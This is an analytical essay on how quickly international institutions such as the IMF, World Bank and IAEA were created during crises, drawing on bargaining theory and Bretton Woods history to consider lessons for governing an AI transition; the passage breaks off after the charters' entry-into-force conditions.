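# How International Institutions Were Built Quickly in Crises, and What Could Carry Over to an AI Transition

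## What counts as fast, and how slow is normal?

An international institution is a lasting body, treaty or set of rules through which several governments act together. Examples include the United Nations and the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Building one usually takes years because governments have to agree on a text, sign it, get it through their legislatures, and then find staff and money. In a few crises they did most of this in weeks or months. In July 1944, for example, 44 governments agreed on the founding texts of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank at a single three-week conference.

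These episodes matter again because of artificial intelligence (AI). *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collects forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, most of them modelled on older organisations. It warns that people who rely on such analogies may underestimate how much global governance has changed since those organisations were founded. An AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do much of the work that people now do, including AI research, might also leave governments only months for work that normally takes them years. Whether they could act that fast depends partly on why they were quick in the past, and on whether they were as quick as people usually say.

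### How a text becomes binding

A joint programme is a temporary, funded effort towards one result, such as a vaccine, and it can close once it has that result, leaving no institution behind. Temporary arrangements also seem to be quicker to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), a study of a random sample of agreements in several fields, found that bargaining lasted twice as long when the agreement had no end date. This is probably because a government that expects to be bound indefinitely has more to gain from holding out for better terms, although governments may also put end dates on agreements about easier subjects. Either way, it would be unfair to judge a permanent organisation by the pace of a two-year programme.

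A treaty goes through several steps before it binds anyone. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording. Governments can sign once the text is adopted, according to American University's *A Beginner's Guide to Environmental Agreements*, though some sign years later. Signing shows that a government intends to join, but it creates only limited duties, chiefly not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. The state formally consents to the treaty's obligations when it ratifies, and in many countries the legislature has to vote first.

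A treaty enters into force on the day it becomes legally binding on the states that have accepted it (InforMEA, *Environmental Governance*, an entry on a UN portal for environmental law). The treaty's text sets the condition, usually a minimum number of ratifications, and a state that has ratified is not bound until that condition is met. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, a student paper by Diallo (2014), treats this threshold as a bargaining tool: the treaty may never bind anyone if negotiators set it too high, or may start without the states that matter if it is too low.

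Governments can avoid this wait by agreeing to apply a treaty before it enters into force, which lawyers call provisional application. They can also make a non-binding agreement, which creates no legal duty and needs no ratification. Much of the work of the G20, a group of large economies, takes this non-binding form, and *International AI Institutions* counts such informal groups as institutions alongside formal organisations. The review also notes a shift in US policy towards non-binding agreements. Such agreements save a great deal of time, but a later government can drop one without breaking the law.

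### Five dates, and one agency

"Fast" means little until one knows when the clock started and when it stopped. Five dates cover most of what matters:

- the trigger, the event or decision that set governments to work
- the first serious draft, the first text that governments used as a basis for bargaining
- agreement, the day they settled the text
- entry into force, which a non-binding agreement does not have
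- first operation, the day the body or programme began its work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites, is a good test of the method because its founding was neither rushed nor famously delayed.

| Date | Event | Months since the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 8 December 1953: President Eisenhower proposes the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations | 0 |
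| First serious draft | August 1955: the United States sends a draft statute to other governments | about 20 |
| Agreement | 23 October 1956: a conference in New York approves the statute | about 34 |
| Entry into force | 29 July 1957 | about 44 |
| First operation | October 1957: the agency's General Conference meets for the first time, in Vienna | about 46 |

How long the IAEA's statute took depends on the starting date. The New York conference opened on 20 September 1956 and approved the statute in under five weeks, and by that count the IAEA is one of the quickest institutions on record. The statute took nearly three years from Eisenhower's speech, and ten from 1946, when governments first argued at the United Nations over international control of atomic energy. The conference was short because smaller groups of governments had already done most of the bargaining.

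Two of the dates in the table also involve some judgement. The first serious draft could be dated some months earlier, because a handful of mostly Western governments had worked on texts before August 1955. The date of first operation is even harder to fix, because the IAEA had a conference, a board and a staff in 1957, but its board approved a first set of inspection rules only in 1961. Most AI proposals use the IAEA as a model for inspection, and counting from those rules would add more than three years.

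The statute took only nine months to go from agreement to entry into force. It required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from a list of five nuclear-capable states (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States). It therefore needed support from important countries, but no single one could block it. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission got the organisation ready, which helps explain why the General Conference could meet about two months after the statute entered into force.

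The hardest part of measuring speed is deciding when to start counting. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available at openparliament.ca, a witness dated the first discussions of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, to 2000–02, followed by ten more years of work and then intensive negotiation in 2012–13. Depending on the starting point, the treaty took either about a year or more than a decade. People tend to choose the starting point that fits the story they already have, timing a celebrated success from the opening of its conference and a notoriously slow negotiation from the first time anyone raised the subject. A fair comparison has to use the same starting point for both and count any earlier preparation separately.

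### Ordinary speed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets the rules for territorial waters, navigation and the seabed, is the standard example of slowness. *A 'Constitution for the Oceans'* (Rocca 2025), a review of Kirsten Sellars's history of the convention, puts the negotiations at over fifty years, because Sellars begins with a League of Nations conference in 1930. The conference that wrote the convention ran from 1973 to 1982. Even nine years is very slow, and it took that long partly because governments decided to treat everything as a single package. In 1958 they had split the law of the sea into four conventions and a protocol on disputes, so that a state could accept the parts it liked.

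The 1982 convention then waited almost twelve years for entry into force, which came on 16 November 1994, according to Cai, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Effect of Negotiation on UNCLOS*. Gamble (1980), in *Post World War II Multilateral Treaty-Making*, had thought it would probably never happen. His evidence was reasonable. The four conventions of 1958 had needed more than six years on average, and only fourteen states had ratified all four together with the protocol. He was wrong all the same, and by a wide margin: by November 2014, Goettsche-Wanli (2014), in *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, could count 166 parties. (Most industrial countries stayed out until governments rewrote the rules on seabed mining in 1994.)

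In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the negotiation was the slow part. It ran from September 1986 to April 1994, or 91 months, according to the table of trade rounds in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012). The resulting agreement, which created the World Trade Organization, took effect only nine months later, on 1 January 1995. The first such round, in 1947, took six months and had 23 participants; the Uruguay Round had 123. Moser and Rose attribute the longer talks to the growing number of participants, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two consecutive rounds in the 1950s and early 1960s had 26 participants each, and the first took 16 months while the second took 22. Agendas also grew, and by 1986 they included services and intellectual property, which are much harder to trade off than tariffs.

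The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was negotiated fairly quickly. Formal talks began in Geneva in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996. (Counted from the 1954 calls for a test ban, it took forty-two years.) But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have all ratified it. It was still not in force seventeen years after adoption (IPS, *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding*, 2013), nor is it after thirty, and Russia, one of the 44, withdrew its ratification in 2023. Judged only by the time taken to reach agreement, this treaty would rank ahead of the IAEA statute.

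These negotiations are well known because they were long or got stuck, so they make normal diplomacy look slower than it is. Rocca mentions that the Genocide Convention of 1948 took two years and the Convention against Torture of 1984 took about six. Larger samples give a slightly better idea of the normal pace.

Moser and Rose timed the negotiating stage of 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009, from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal. The average was 28 months, with a wide spread; they give no median. In their model, doubling the number of partners lowers the likelihood that unfinished talks conclude at any given moment by a little over a third, and talks that span more than one region conclude at about half the rate of talks within a region. A global treaty on a contested subject should therefore take longer than 28 months, other things being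 equal. The sample includes only signed agreements, so the average leaves out talks that collapsed or were still under way.

The length of a negotiation may also depend on who makes the first proposal. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) examined 168 agreements and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, negotiations ran longer on security and shorter on other subjects.

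*Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), covers how long 50 treaties took to enter into force after they were agreed. KEI is an advocacy group that works on intellectual property, and 29 of the treaties concern that field. Their median wait was 3.56 years. The median for the other 21, which include the climate, tobacco and children's rights conventions, was 1.86 years. KEI does not explain how it chose the treaties, and those not yet in force have no waiting time to count, so the medians again understate the typical wait. At least one date is also wrong, since the table has the landmine treaty entering into force in 2009 instead of 1999. Correcting it lowers the second group's median only slightly, to 1.81 years, but lowers its mean by about six months.

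A more recent treaty, a convention on the judicial sale of ships, also fits this range. Governments adopted it in December 2022, and according to the United Nations it met its conditions for entry into force two years and eight months later, in August 2025. The treaty is technical, little known and almost unopposed.

Together, these figures suggest that a treaty takes somewhat over two years to negotiate and about two more to become law, or four to five years in all, though some take ten years or never take effect. This estimate is crude because it adds an average for trade deals to a median for quite different treaties, and neither figure covers the whole period from trigger to first operation. The baseline for that whole period rests on examples, and the IAEA, at just under four years, looks about normal or slightly quick. By this standard, an institution that is at work within two years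 of its trigger is fast, and one at work within a year is exceptional.

Treaty-making may also have slowed since the 1990s. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, finds that states still regularly seek new treaties, but that the traditional great powers are currently unable to negotiate new binding rules. If so, the normal speed of the 1990s is an optimistic estimate for the 2020s.

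### The cases, and the trouble with famous ones

The cases to compare with this baseline are the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, the UN Charter of 1945 and the failure to agree on atomic control soon afterwards, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer, the G20's response to the financial crisis of 2008, the COVID-19 vaccines, and the hotlines that rival powers set up after dangerous scares. They are well documented, so most of the five dates can be established. They also took different legal routes, so a condition found in all of them is less likely to be peculiar to treaty law. Bretton Woods and the Charter needed ratification, the Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten existing controls without ratifying again, the G20 made non-binding commitments, and the vaccine efforts were largely joint programmes.

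These few fast cases are still a biased sample of the more than 70,000 treaties the United Nations had registered between 1945 and 2017, because people remember them for having worked. Even that register leaves out the attempts that came to nothing. The Union of International Associations records that only 43 of the 53 inter-American treaties held by the Organization of American States had entered into force by July 1984. All 53 had at least reached a text, whereas a crisis in which ministers met, disagreed and went home leaves no treaty to count. Finding that every fast success began with a frightening event would tell us very little if most frightening events produced no institution, so the successes need to be compared with crises of similar size that produced little.

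## Why would a crisis speed up agreement?

A crisis can speed up agreement by making delay so harmful that governments drop demands they would otherwise have held out for. It can also draw so much attention to a problem that leaders push a decision past the people who would normally block it. Economists have mostly studied the harm from delay, while political scientists have concentrated on attention. On both accounts, some crises should slow agreement, which may partly explain why many frightening events don't lead to new institutions.

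### The cost of holding out

Governments often agree that they want a deal but disagree about its terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of a trade dispute in which the United States and France each refuse to back down over a French concession. He models such standoffs as a war of attrition, in which each side endures the harm from delay in the hope that the other concedes first.

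In a simple version, two identical states must agree on one of two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each state loses c for every month without a deal and gains V if it gets its preferred deal instead of the other. Neither knows when the other will concede, only how likely it is to do so in any given month. A state that holds out for one more month loses c and gains, on average, V times the chance that the other concedes that month. In equilibrium the loss equals the expected gain, so each state concedes at a rate of c/V a month. Since either state can concede, a deal arrives at a rate of 2c/V a month, and the expected delay is V/(2c) months.

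| | c | V | Expected delay | Chance of a deal within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 | 60 | 30 months | 33% |
| A crisis raises the cost of delay | 10 | 60 | 3 months | 98% |
| A crisis raises the cost of delay and the stakes | 10 | 600 | 30 months | 33% |

If a crisis makes each month of delay ten times as harmful, the expected wait for agreement falls from thirty months to three. But if it also makes the better terms ten times as valuable, the wait returns to thirty months, and each month does ten times as much harm as before the crisis. So even a severe crisis speeds up agreement only if it raises the harm from delay by a larger proportion than it raises the value of winning the better terms. A banking panic probably does this, since every day of delay loses money whatever the final terms. A crisis over a new weapon may not, because the terms could decide which state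 is stronger afterwards.

In this model, the crisis shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the states' total losses from it. In ordinary times, two states each lose 1 a month for thirty months, or 60 between them. In the crisis, they each lose 10 a month for three months, which is also 60. On average, these losses equal the value of the better terms each state was holding out for.

These results depend on strong assumptions. If the crisis hurts one state more than the other, the model implies that the state hurt more tends to win, a result few diplomats would recognise. This happens because each state's rate of concession has to keep the other state indifferent between waiting and giving in, so a state concedes faster when waiting hurts its opponent more. The game also has other equilibria, including some in which one side gives in on the first day because both expect it to. And with 190 governments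 negotiating instead of two, one government's concession may not produce an agreement.

Fearon thinks the most restrictive assumption in his model is probably that only two deals are possible. Real negotiators can usually find a compromise between the two, and in standard models where both sides know everything and can offer anything, they agree at once. He suggests two reasons why standoffs might still occur. Leaders may find each new offer hard to produce because their own ministries and interest groups must accept it first. A state may also hold out to prove that it can withstand the delay, which only makes sense if the other side is unsure whether it can.

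### Not knowing who will give in first

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) presents a model based on this kind of uncertainty. The model is meant to explain why countries run unsustainable budget deficits for years when everyone can see that taxes will have to rise. Alesina and Drazen found it unconvincing to say, as most people did, that governments wait until things get really bad, because governments can see the trouble coming, and those that wait would have to be less rational than the rest.

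In their model, a shock cuts tax revenue. The government fills the gap with debt and with harmful methods such as inflation until two groups in society settle who will pay the new taxes. The group that gives in pays more than half of those taxes. Each group knows how badly inflation hurts its own members, but not how badly it hurts the other group.

At first each group has some hope that its opponent is suffering badly and will concede almost immediately. When neither concedes, each learns that the other is suffering less than it had hoped. The chance of a quick win shrinks as time passes, and eventually the group that is suffering more decides that holding out another month isn't worth it. This removes the strange result of the simpler model, because the side with the higher costs now concedes first. Fearon finds the same for states when he adds private information to his model.

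If everyone knew which side was suffering most, that side would have no reason to wait and would concede at once. A crisis that visibly hits one state much harder than another could therefore lead to a very quick agreement on the luckier state's terms. By contrast, a 2026 paper on AI governance from Chatham House, a London think tank, lists harm that falls equally on all the major powers as one of its conditions for lasting reform. The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider what happens after a deal is signed. Fearon shows that a lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break it, though less so while having no deal would be very damaging. A state that accepts bad terms in an emergency may therefore keep to them only until the emergency is over.

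Alesina and Drazen also find that higher costs of delay bring agreement forward, while a more unequal split of the burden pushes it back. If the burden is unequal enough and the cost of waiting low enough, neither side ever gives in. France seems to have gone through both situations between the wars. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. The Conservatives wanted more indirect taxes, the Socialists wanted a levy on capital, and parliament rejected the plan. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and capital left the country. A tax bill in 1924 brought only temporary relief, and Raymond Poincaré finally stabilised the budget in 1926. Large deficits returned in the 1930s, when prices were falling, and France still hadn't solved the problem when the Second World War began. Alesina and Drazen suggest that without high inflation,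 delay may never have seemed painful enough for anyone to concede.

Poincaré's 1926 programme closely resembled his 1924 one. Germany in 1923 and Israel in 1985 also ended very high inflation with measures similar to ones that had failed or that the government had rejected. If international agreements work the same way, some of the fast ones will contain terms that governments had refused for years, and the crisis will have shortened the time they were willing to keep refusing. Alesina and Drazen chose these episodes to motivate their model, though, so the episodes can't also be used to test it.

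### Do crises help?

Drazen and Vittorio Grilli extended the argument in a 1993 article on the benefit of crises for economic reform. If very high inflation makes rival groups settle, a sharp crisis can leave a country better off than a long period of bearable trouble. Measures that soften the pain can backfire for the same reason. Linking wages to prices protects people from inflation, but it also lets them hold out longer, and in Drazen and Grilli's model the delay cancels the benefit. Economists disagree about foreign aid on similar grounds, because it can either reduce the sacrifice that reform requires or make that sacrifice easier to put off.

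Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the war-of-attrition model on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to bring large deficits and inflation under control during a crisis. They were also more likely to do so if they had just taken office, had a large majority or a presidential system, or placed fewer constraints on the executive. Crises led to action more often under strong governments than under weak ones. Part of the effect of crises may arise because unusually large deficits tend to shrink anyway, but that wouldn't explain why the type of government matters.

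The evidence is weaker for reform in general. Economists who studied trade, farming and finance found that democracies neither opened nor closed their economies after financial crises, while autocracies became less liberal in several sectors. Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* acknowledges Drazen and Grilli's influence but argues that political crises prompt reform more than economic ones do. The model would roughly predict these mixed results. A fast-growing deficit gets more expensive every month, so c rises. A protected industry may be no more costly to the country after a crash than before it, and its owners may have more to lose.

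All of this evidence comes from inside countries, where an election or a decree can end a stalemate. Germany's government, for example, ended its deadlock in 1923 with a law that let it act by decree. No one at a conference can overrule a sovereign state in this way, so international standoffs might well last longer even when delay does as much harm.

### Why lasting deals are harder to reach

The longer a deal will last, the more the better terms are worth. Suppose they are worth 2 a month to whichever state gets them. Ignoring any discount for the distant future, they are worth 60 over a thirty-month deal and 600 over a twenty-five-year deal. At the crisis-level cost of 10 a month, the two states would take three months on average to settle the short deal and thirty months to settle the long one.

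Fearon's 1998 paper mainly argues that a long time horizon makes it harder for states to reach an agreement, because better terms become worth fighting over. This went against the usual view among political scientists that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future and expect to keep meeting, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon accepts that this helps states keep an agreement once they have one. He contrasts central banks that cooperate briefly to steady a currency with states founding an international regime whose rules could bind them for decades.

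Long horizons don't always produce a standoff. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time. There is some evidence from real agreements that longer horizons slow bargaining. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* tested this claim and found slower bargaining where there was no end date. Its practical lesson is that negotiators can reach agreement faster by setting an end date, if they are willing to risk a less durable agreement.

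Enforcement also affects how quickly states agree. If they expect that nobody could detect or punish cheating, better terms are worth nothing to them and they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects them to talk about monitoring, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. A very quick agreement may therefore be a bad sign, because states can easily make promises they don't intend to keep. But if only one of the possible deals is enforceable, the states have nothing to bargain over and should accept it immediately.

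### Sudden attention and a proposal that is ready

The bargaining models start with governments that already know their choices and care about them, but most problems never get that far. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, described how some do in a 1984 book about federal health and transport policy. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists work on their preferred solutions for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Occasionally a problem becomes pressing or a new administration arrives, and a proposal briefly has a real chance. Kingdon called this a policy window, and his term for people who use it to attach their solution to a current problem was policy entrepreneurs. Since a window may close before anyone can work out a new plan, the plans that succeed usually already exist.

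Thomas Birkland's 1997 book on disasters and policy describes the events that open such windows, which he calls focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or hints at greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at almost the same time as officials do, so officials and industries have little chance to play it down first. Before the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, for example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. It passed one in August 1990, drawing much of the content from those earlier arguments.

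Kingdon and Birkland wrote about one country, and their ideas may not carry over to dealings between governments. Chatham House applies similar ideas internationally and cites the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, after which governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. It adds that authority tends to become concentrated in an emergency, which lets leaders get around veto points, the people or bodies that can block a decision. This fits the finding by Alesina and colleagues that crises have more effect when the government is strong. But Chatham House also finds that the response fragments or stalls where people dispute the legitimacy of that authority.

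WannaCry, a piece of malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, shows how little international action a focusing event can produce when institutions are unprepared. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and caused about $8 billion in damage worldwide. Britain, which had recently set up a national cyber security centre, reorganised how it handles such attacks. Almost nothing followed internationally because, according to Chatham House, no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism prepared. The attack was also over quickly, after a researcher stopped its spread that same evening by buying a domain name. In a war-of-attrition model, this would help explain the lack of an agreement, since each further month without one did governments very little harm.

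Prepared proposals shorten the time between the trigger and the first serious draft, sometimes to nothing, while the prospect of serious harm from delay shortens the bargaining over that draft. Prepared proposals also help with the bargaining, because a compromise that officials have already worked out removes one of Fearon's reasons for long standoffs, the difficulty of producing a new offer. Neither factor helps much with ratification, because by the time legislatures vote, attention may have shifted to other issues and delay may have become less harmful.

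### How a crisis can slow things down

Delay in these models comes from uncertainty, and a crisis often creates more of it. Governments may not know how badly they have been hit, let alone how badly their rivals have, so each can believe for a while that the other is about to give in. Optimism about future bargaining power also causes delay. In Simsek and Yildiz's *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, negotiators hold back when they expect a coming event, such as an election, to strengthen their position. While a crisis is still unfolding, several governments can hope to come out of it ahead, even though not all of them can.

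Leaders also run short of time. The ministers who would have to approve an international agreement are also trying to keep banks open or hospitals supplied, and they can easily put off a foreign government's draft. This is more a reasonable guess than a measured effect, but the WannaCry cyberattack gives a small example of central authorities failing to keep up. Some British hospital trusts shut down their computer systems as a precaution because they hadn't received central advice early enough. A crowded agenda probably does the most harm when the agreement still has to be written, and less when leaders only have to approve a text their staff finished earlier.

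Blame may be the most damaging of all. If one country appears to have caused the harm, accepting new rules can look like admitting fault, and the others may prefer compensation or punishment to a joint solution. During COVID-19, governments disputed where the virus came from and whose fault it was, experts became political targets, and countries competed for vaccines, despite the scale and urgency of the crisis. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, but its member states did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until May 2025. Even then, Chatham House found that guidance on fair access to vaccines and steady funding was either missing or non-binding.

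## How did Bretton Woods finish in three weeks?

The Bretton Woods conference opened on 1 July 1944 at a mountain hotel in New Hampshire and closed on 22 July, three days later than planned. About 730 delegates from 44 Allied countries agreed on the charters of two new institutions. The International Monetary Fund (the IMF, or the Fund) would oversee exchange rates and lend to countries that were short of foreign currency, while the World Bank would lend for reconstruction and development. The delegates finished in three weeks largely because American and British officials had already settled the main points. Mikesell, a US Treasury economist who worked on the conference's secretariat, calls it a drafting meeting in his memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994).

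Timed in the same way as the IAEA, Bretton Woods doesn't look fast.

| Date | Event | Months since the trigger | Same stage for the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 14 December 1941: Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, asks his adviser Harry Dexter White for a plan for a postwar international currency | 0 | 0 |
| First serious draft | March 1943: the United States sends White's plan for the Fund to other governments | about 15 | about 20 |
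| Agreement | 22 July 1944: the conference closes | about 31 | about 34 |
| Entry into force | 27 December 1945 | about 48 | about 44 |
| First operation | March 1946: the governors of both institutions meet for the first time, in Savannah, Georgia | about 51 | about 46 |

Countries agreed on the IMF and the World Bank slightly faster than they did on the IAEA, but the two institutions took slightly longer to start work. They took more than five years if starting work means lending, which the Fund began only in 1947.

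The date of the trigger is the least certain of these. According to a story that circulated in the Treasury, Morgenthau dreamt about an international currency and telephoned White early the next morning, a Sunday, one week after Pearl Harbor. A colleague later said White had written an outline some months before the call. In Britain, the economist John Maynard Keynes had been thinking about the subject since November 1940. Counted from then, the agreement took 44 months.

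### The drafts

Parts of White's plan came from a proposal for an Inter-American Bank, which US and Latin American officials designed in 1939 and 1940, with White leading the drafting. The bank would have had $100 million in capital and lent for economic development, but New York banks opposed it, as did isolationists and conservatives in Congress, which never approved it (Helleiner 2009, *The Contemporary Reform of Global Financial Governance*). In early 1942, White put the bank's main features, direct development loans and guarantees for private ones, into his first World Bank plan (Helleiner 2015, *International Policy Coordination for Development*). The Fund's short-term loans grew out of similar loans that the US Treasury had been making to Latin American governments since 1936. White therefore had a proposal ready, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict, although he had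 developed much of it for a different problem, German influence in Latin America.

Keynes began work on his plan for an international clearing union after Britain's Ministry of Information asked him to answer German propaganda promising a "New Order" for the European economy. By September 1941 the plan was circulating in the British Treasury. He and White wrote their first drafts without seeing each other's.

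White's first complete draft, dated April 1942, would have let the Fund object to a member's banking or price policies and let the Bank finance food relief and the production of raw materials. From May 1942, a committee of officials from several departments, chaired by White, cut the plan down. White readily gave up powers that other departments considered theirs. He and his colleagues also dropped a scheme for settling poor countries' defaulted debts, partly because they doubted that Congress would accept it. White wanted an international conference as soon as possible, but in July 1942 Dean Acheson of the State Department insisted on talking to Britain and other large countries first. By the time formal talks with Britain began in the spring of 1943, the American officials had spent about a year arguing among themselves and could defend a single position.

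The British and American governments published their plans in April 1943, and experts from nineteen countries discussed them in Washington that June. Only British and American officials took part in the decisive bargaining. They met nine times between 15 September and 9 October, then continued by letter and cable until they published a Joint Statement on the Fund's principles on 21 April 1944. Canada often mediated. Governments in exile spoke for most of the other industrial countries and had little authority, and much of the developing world was still under colonial rule. *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods* (Ikenberry 1993) also describes the agreements as largely the product of Anglo-American negotiation.

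Officials from seventeen countries then spent the second half of June in Atlantic City, preparing the agenda and considering about seventy amendments. Mikesell recalls that he and his Treasury colleagues spent much of their time writing memoranda against the amendments, and were more interested in criticising other delegations' ideas than in judging them on their merits.

Governments had prepared far less for the World Bank than for the Fund. British and American officials spent only one day on it in the autumn of 1943, and the Joint Statement didn't cover it. On the ship to America, the British and other delegations wrote a new version, the "Boat Draft", under which the Bank could call on 80 per cent of its capital only to cover defaults. The Americans accepted this provision, and the conference finished the Bank's charter about five weeks later. Long preparation therefore can't fully explain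 why Bretton Woods finished so quickly. The Bank was probably quick because governments cared less about its terms, as the war-of-attrition model would predict. Britain, for instance, didn't expect to borrow from it.

### Where American power decided the result

Keynes and White both wanted stable currencies and an end to the discriminatory payment rules of the 1930s, but they disagreed about how much credit to supply and who would supply it.

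Under Keynes's plan, each country would have an account at the clearing union in a new currency called bancor. A country that spent more abroad than it earned would run up an overdraft, within a limit set by its quota. A country that earned more than it spent would build up a credit and would have to accept whatever bancor came in. No one would pay anything in at the start. Under White's plan, members would instead pay gold and their own currencies into a Fund, and a member in difficulty could draw out the currency it needed. A creditor country could lose no more than it had agreed to contribute.

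This difference was enormous for the United States, which expected to be the main creditor. Keynes suggested quotas worth 75 per cent of prewar trade, which had been about $50 billion a year, so the quotas would have totalled about $38 billion. If the US quota was $8 billion, other countries could overdraw by up to a combined $30 billion, and in the worst case the United States would have to provide all of that credit. One Treasury economist used Iceland as an example. If Iceland had a national output of $100 million and the union's quotas totalled $30 billion, it could have to lend the rest of the world nearly 300 times its annual output.

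Defenders of the clearing union called these cases unrealistic. Other countries would have surpluses too, and the union's board could put conditions on any country whose overdraft passed half its quota. They were probably right about the economics. But the Americans believed Congress would never accept such a commitment, and by September 1943 the British had given up on it.

| | Keynes's plan | White's plan, 1942–43 | The Fund's charter, 1944 |
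|---|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Overdrafts in bancor | Gold and currencies paid in by members | As White proposed |
| Total quotas | About $38 billion | At least $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Largest US commitment | About $30 billion | The US contribution | $2.75 billion |
| Right to borrow | Automatic at first, with conditions on large overdrafts | The Fund can set conditions | Conditions allowed, in ambiguous wording |
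| Pressure on surplus countries | Charges on large credit balances | Members can restrict trade with a country whose currency runs short in the Fund | As White proposed |
| Changing an exchange rate | Fairly free | Needs three-quarters of the votes, which gives the United States a veto | Free up to 10 per cent, then needs the Fund's consent |

An IMF article on White (1998) attributes the result to American economic and political strength rather than to the superiority of White's ideas. Benn Steil, a historian of the conference, made a similar argument in a debate reported by the IMF (2015), saying that the United States had all the leverage, in part because it held two-thirds of the world's monetary gold. The United States could also wait, while Britain would need a great deal of money after the war and could get it only from Washington. Everyone knew which side was worse off, so Britain's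 quick abandonment of the clearing union fits Alesina and Drazen's model.

Britain did win some concessions. White had to abandon a provision in his first draft that would have let the United States block a change in any other member's exchange rate. The British also secured a transition period in which members could keep their currency controls. Both concessions gave governments more freedom at home at no cost to the US Treasury.

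### Three weeks in New Hampshire

The conference worked in three commissions. White chaired the one on the Fund, Keynes the one on the Bank, and Eduardo Suárez, Mexico's finance minister, the one on the remaining subjects. Each commission had committees on topics such as quotas and management. American officials both ran the secretariat and advised the US delegation, and Mikesell says the distinction between the two roles made no practical difference. These officials could usually keep proposals that conflicted with the Joint Statement out of the text, and Mikesell calls the democratic procedure a facade.

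The conference still had to settle the quotas, which determined how much each country paid in, how much it could borrow and how many votes it had. Mikesell had written the formula himself. In April 1943 White told him roughly what the answers should be: $2.9 billion for the United States, about half that for Britain, slightly less for the Soviet Union and less again for China. President Roosevelt had already approved this ranking of the four main allies. Mikesell had to find a calculation that produced it, and he did so in four days:

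quota = (2% of national income + 5% of gold and dollar reserves + 10% of average imports + 10% of the largest variation in exports) × (1 + exports ÷ national income)

An imaginary country might have a national income of $10 billion, reserves, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and exports that varied by up to $500 million. The four terms in the first bracket would then be $200 million, $50 million, $100 million and $50 million. Multiplying their sum by 1.1 gives a quota of $440 million. Half of this quota comes from the national income term, but only the United States and Britain had official national income figures in 1943. Mikesell estimated the rest and admits he took some liberties with them to reach the results White wanted.

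He couldn't make the formula put China ahead of France. Calculated honestly, it would have given France $700–800 million and China $350 million, so the Treasury changed the numbers. At Bretton Woods the quota committee recommended $550 million for China and $450 million for France.

White told Mikesell to keep the quota formula secret. When more than half the committee members present objected to their quotas and several asked where the figures came from, Mikesell rambled for twenty minutes, trying to make them sound scientific. After a long silence, Louis Rasminsky of Canada, who had already promised the Americans his support, said he was satisfied and moved to accept the list. Pierre Mendès-France, who led the French delegation, later confronted Mikesell in the hotel's main hall and flew into a rage when Morgenthau told him that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place. Australia, France,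 India and Iran still had formal reservations at the end, but none of them refused to sign over the quotas.

The Soviet Union nearly did refuse, over its contribution to the Bank. It had bargained its Fund quota up to $1.2 billion but would subscribe only $900 million to the Bank. To make up for this and for smaller Latin American contributions, Canada and China increased their subscriptions and the United States added $425 million to its own. At the closing session, Morgenthau announced that Moscow had just agreed to pay the full $1.2 billion.

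Mikesell helped the Americans run the conference, so he knew how they did it, but he was badly placed to notice what smaller delegations achieved. Those delegations could change the text where the change didn't alter who controlled the money. Nineteen of the 44 delegations were Latin American, and Helleiner shows that when the Soviet Union wanted the Bank to concentrate on war damage, the Latin Americans successfully insisted that development have at least equal standing. Kurt Schuler, in the same debate as Steil, pointed to a Mexican suggestion that led to a rule requiring some decisions to have the support of half the member countries as well as two-thirds of the votes. The Cato Institute's *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered* reports that delegates actively debated proposals for larger quotas and for directors representing regions such as the Middle East, but voted them down.

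The Cato Institute's article also says that the events of the day did not drive the discussions, although Allied troops had landed in Normandy less than a month before the conference began. The war helped indirectly, by weakening or removing most of the governments that might have resisted an Anglo-American plan and by convincing many people that the economic quarrels of the 1930s had helped cause it.

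### After the signing

White wrote in 1942 that the new institutions should be running by the end of the war, but neither legally existed when Japan surrendered in August 1945. The charters could take effect only after governments holding a large majority of the quotas accepted them, and the United States alone held nearly a third.

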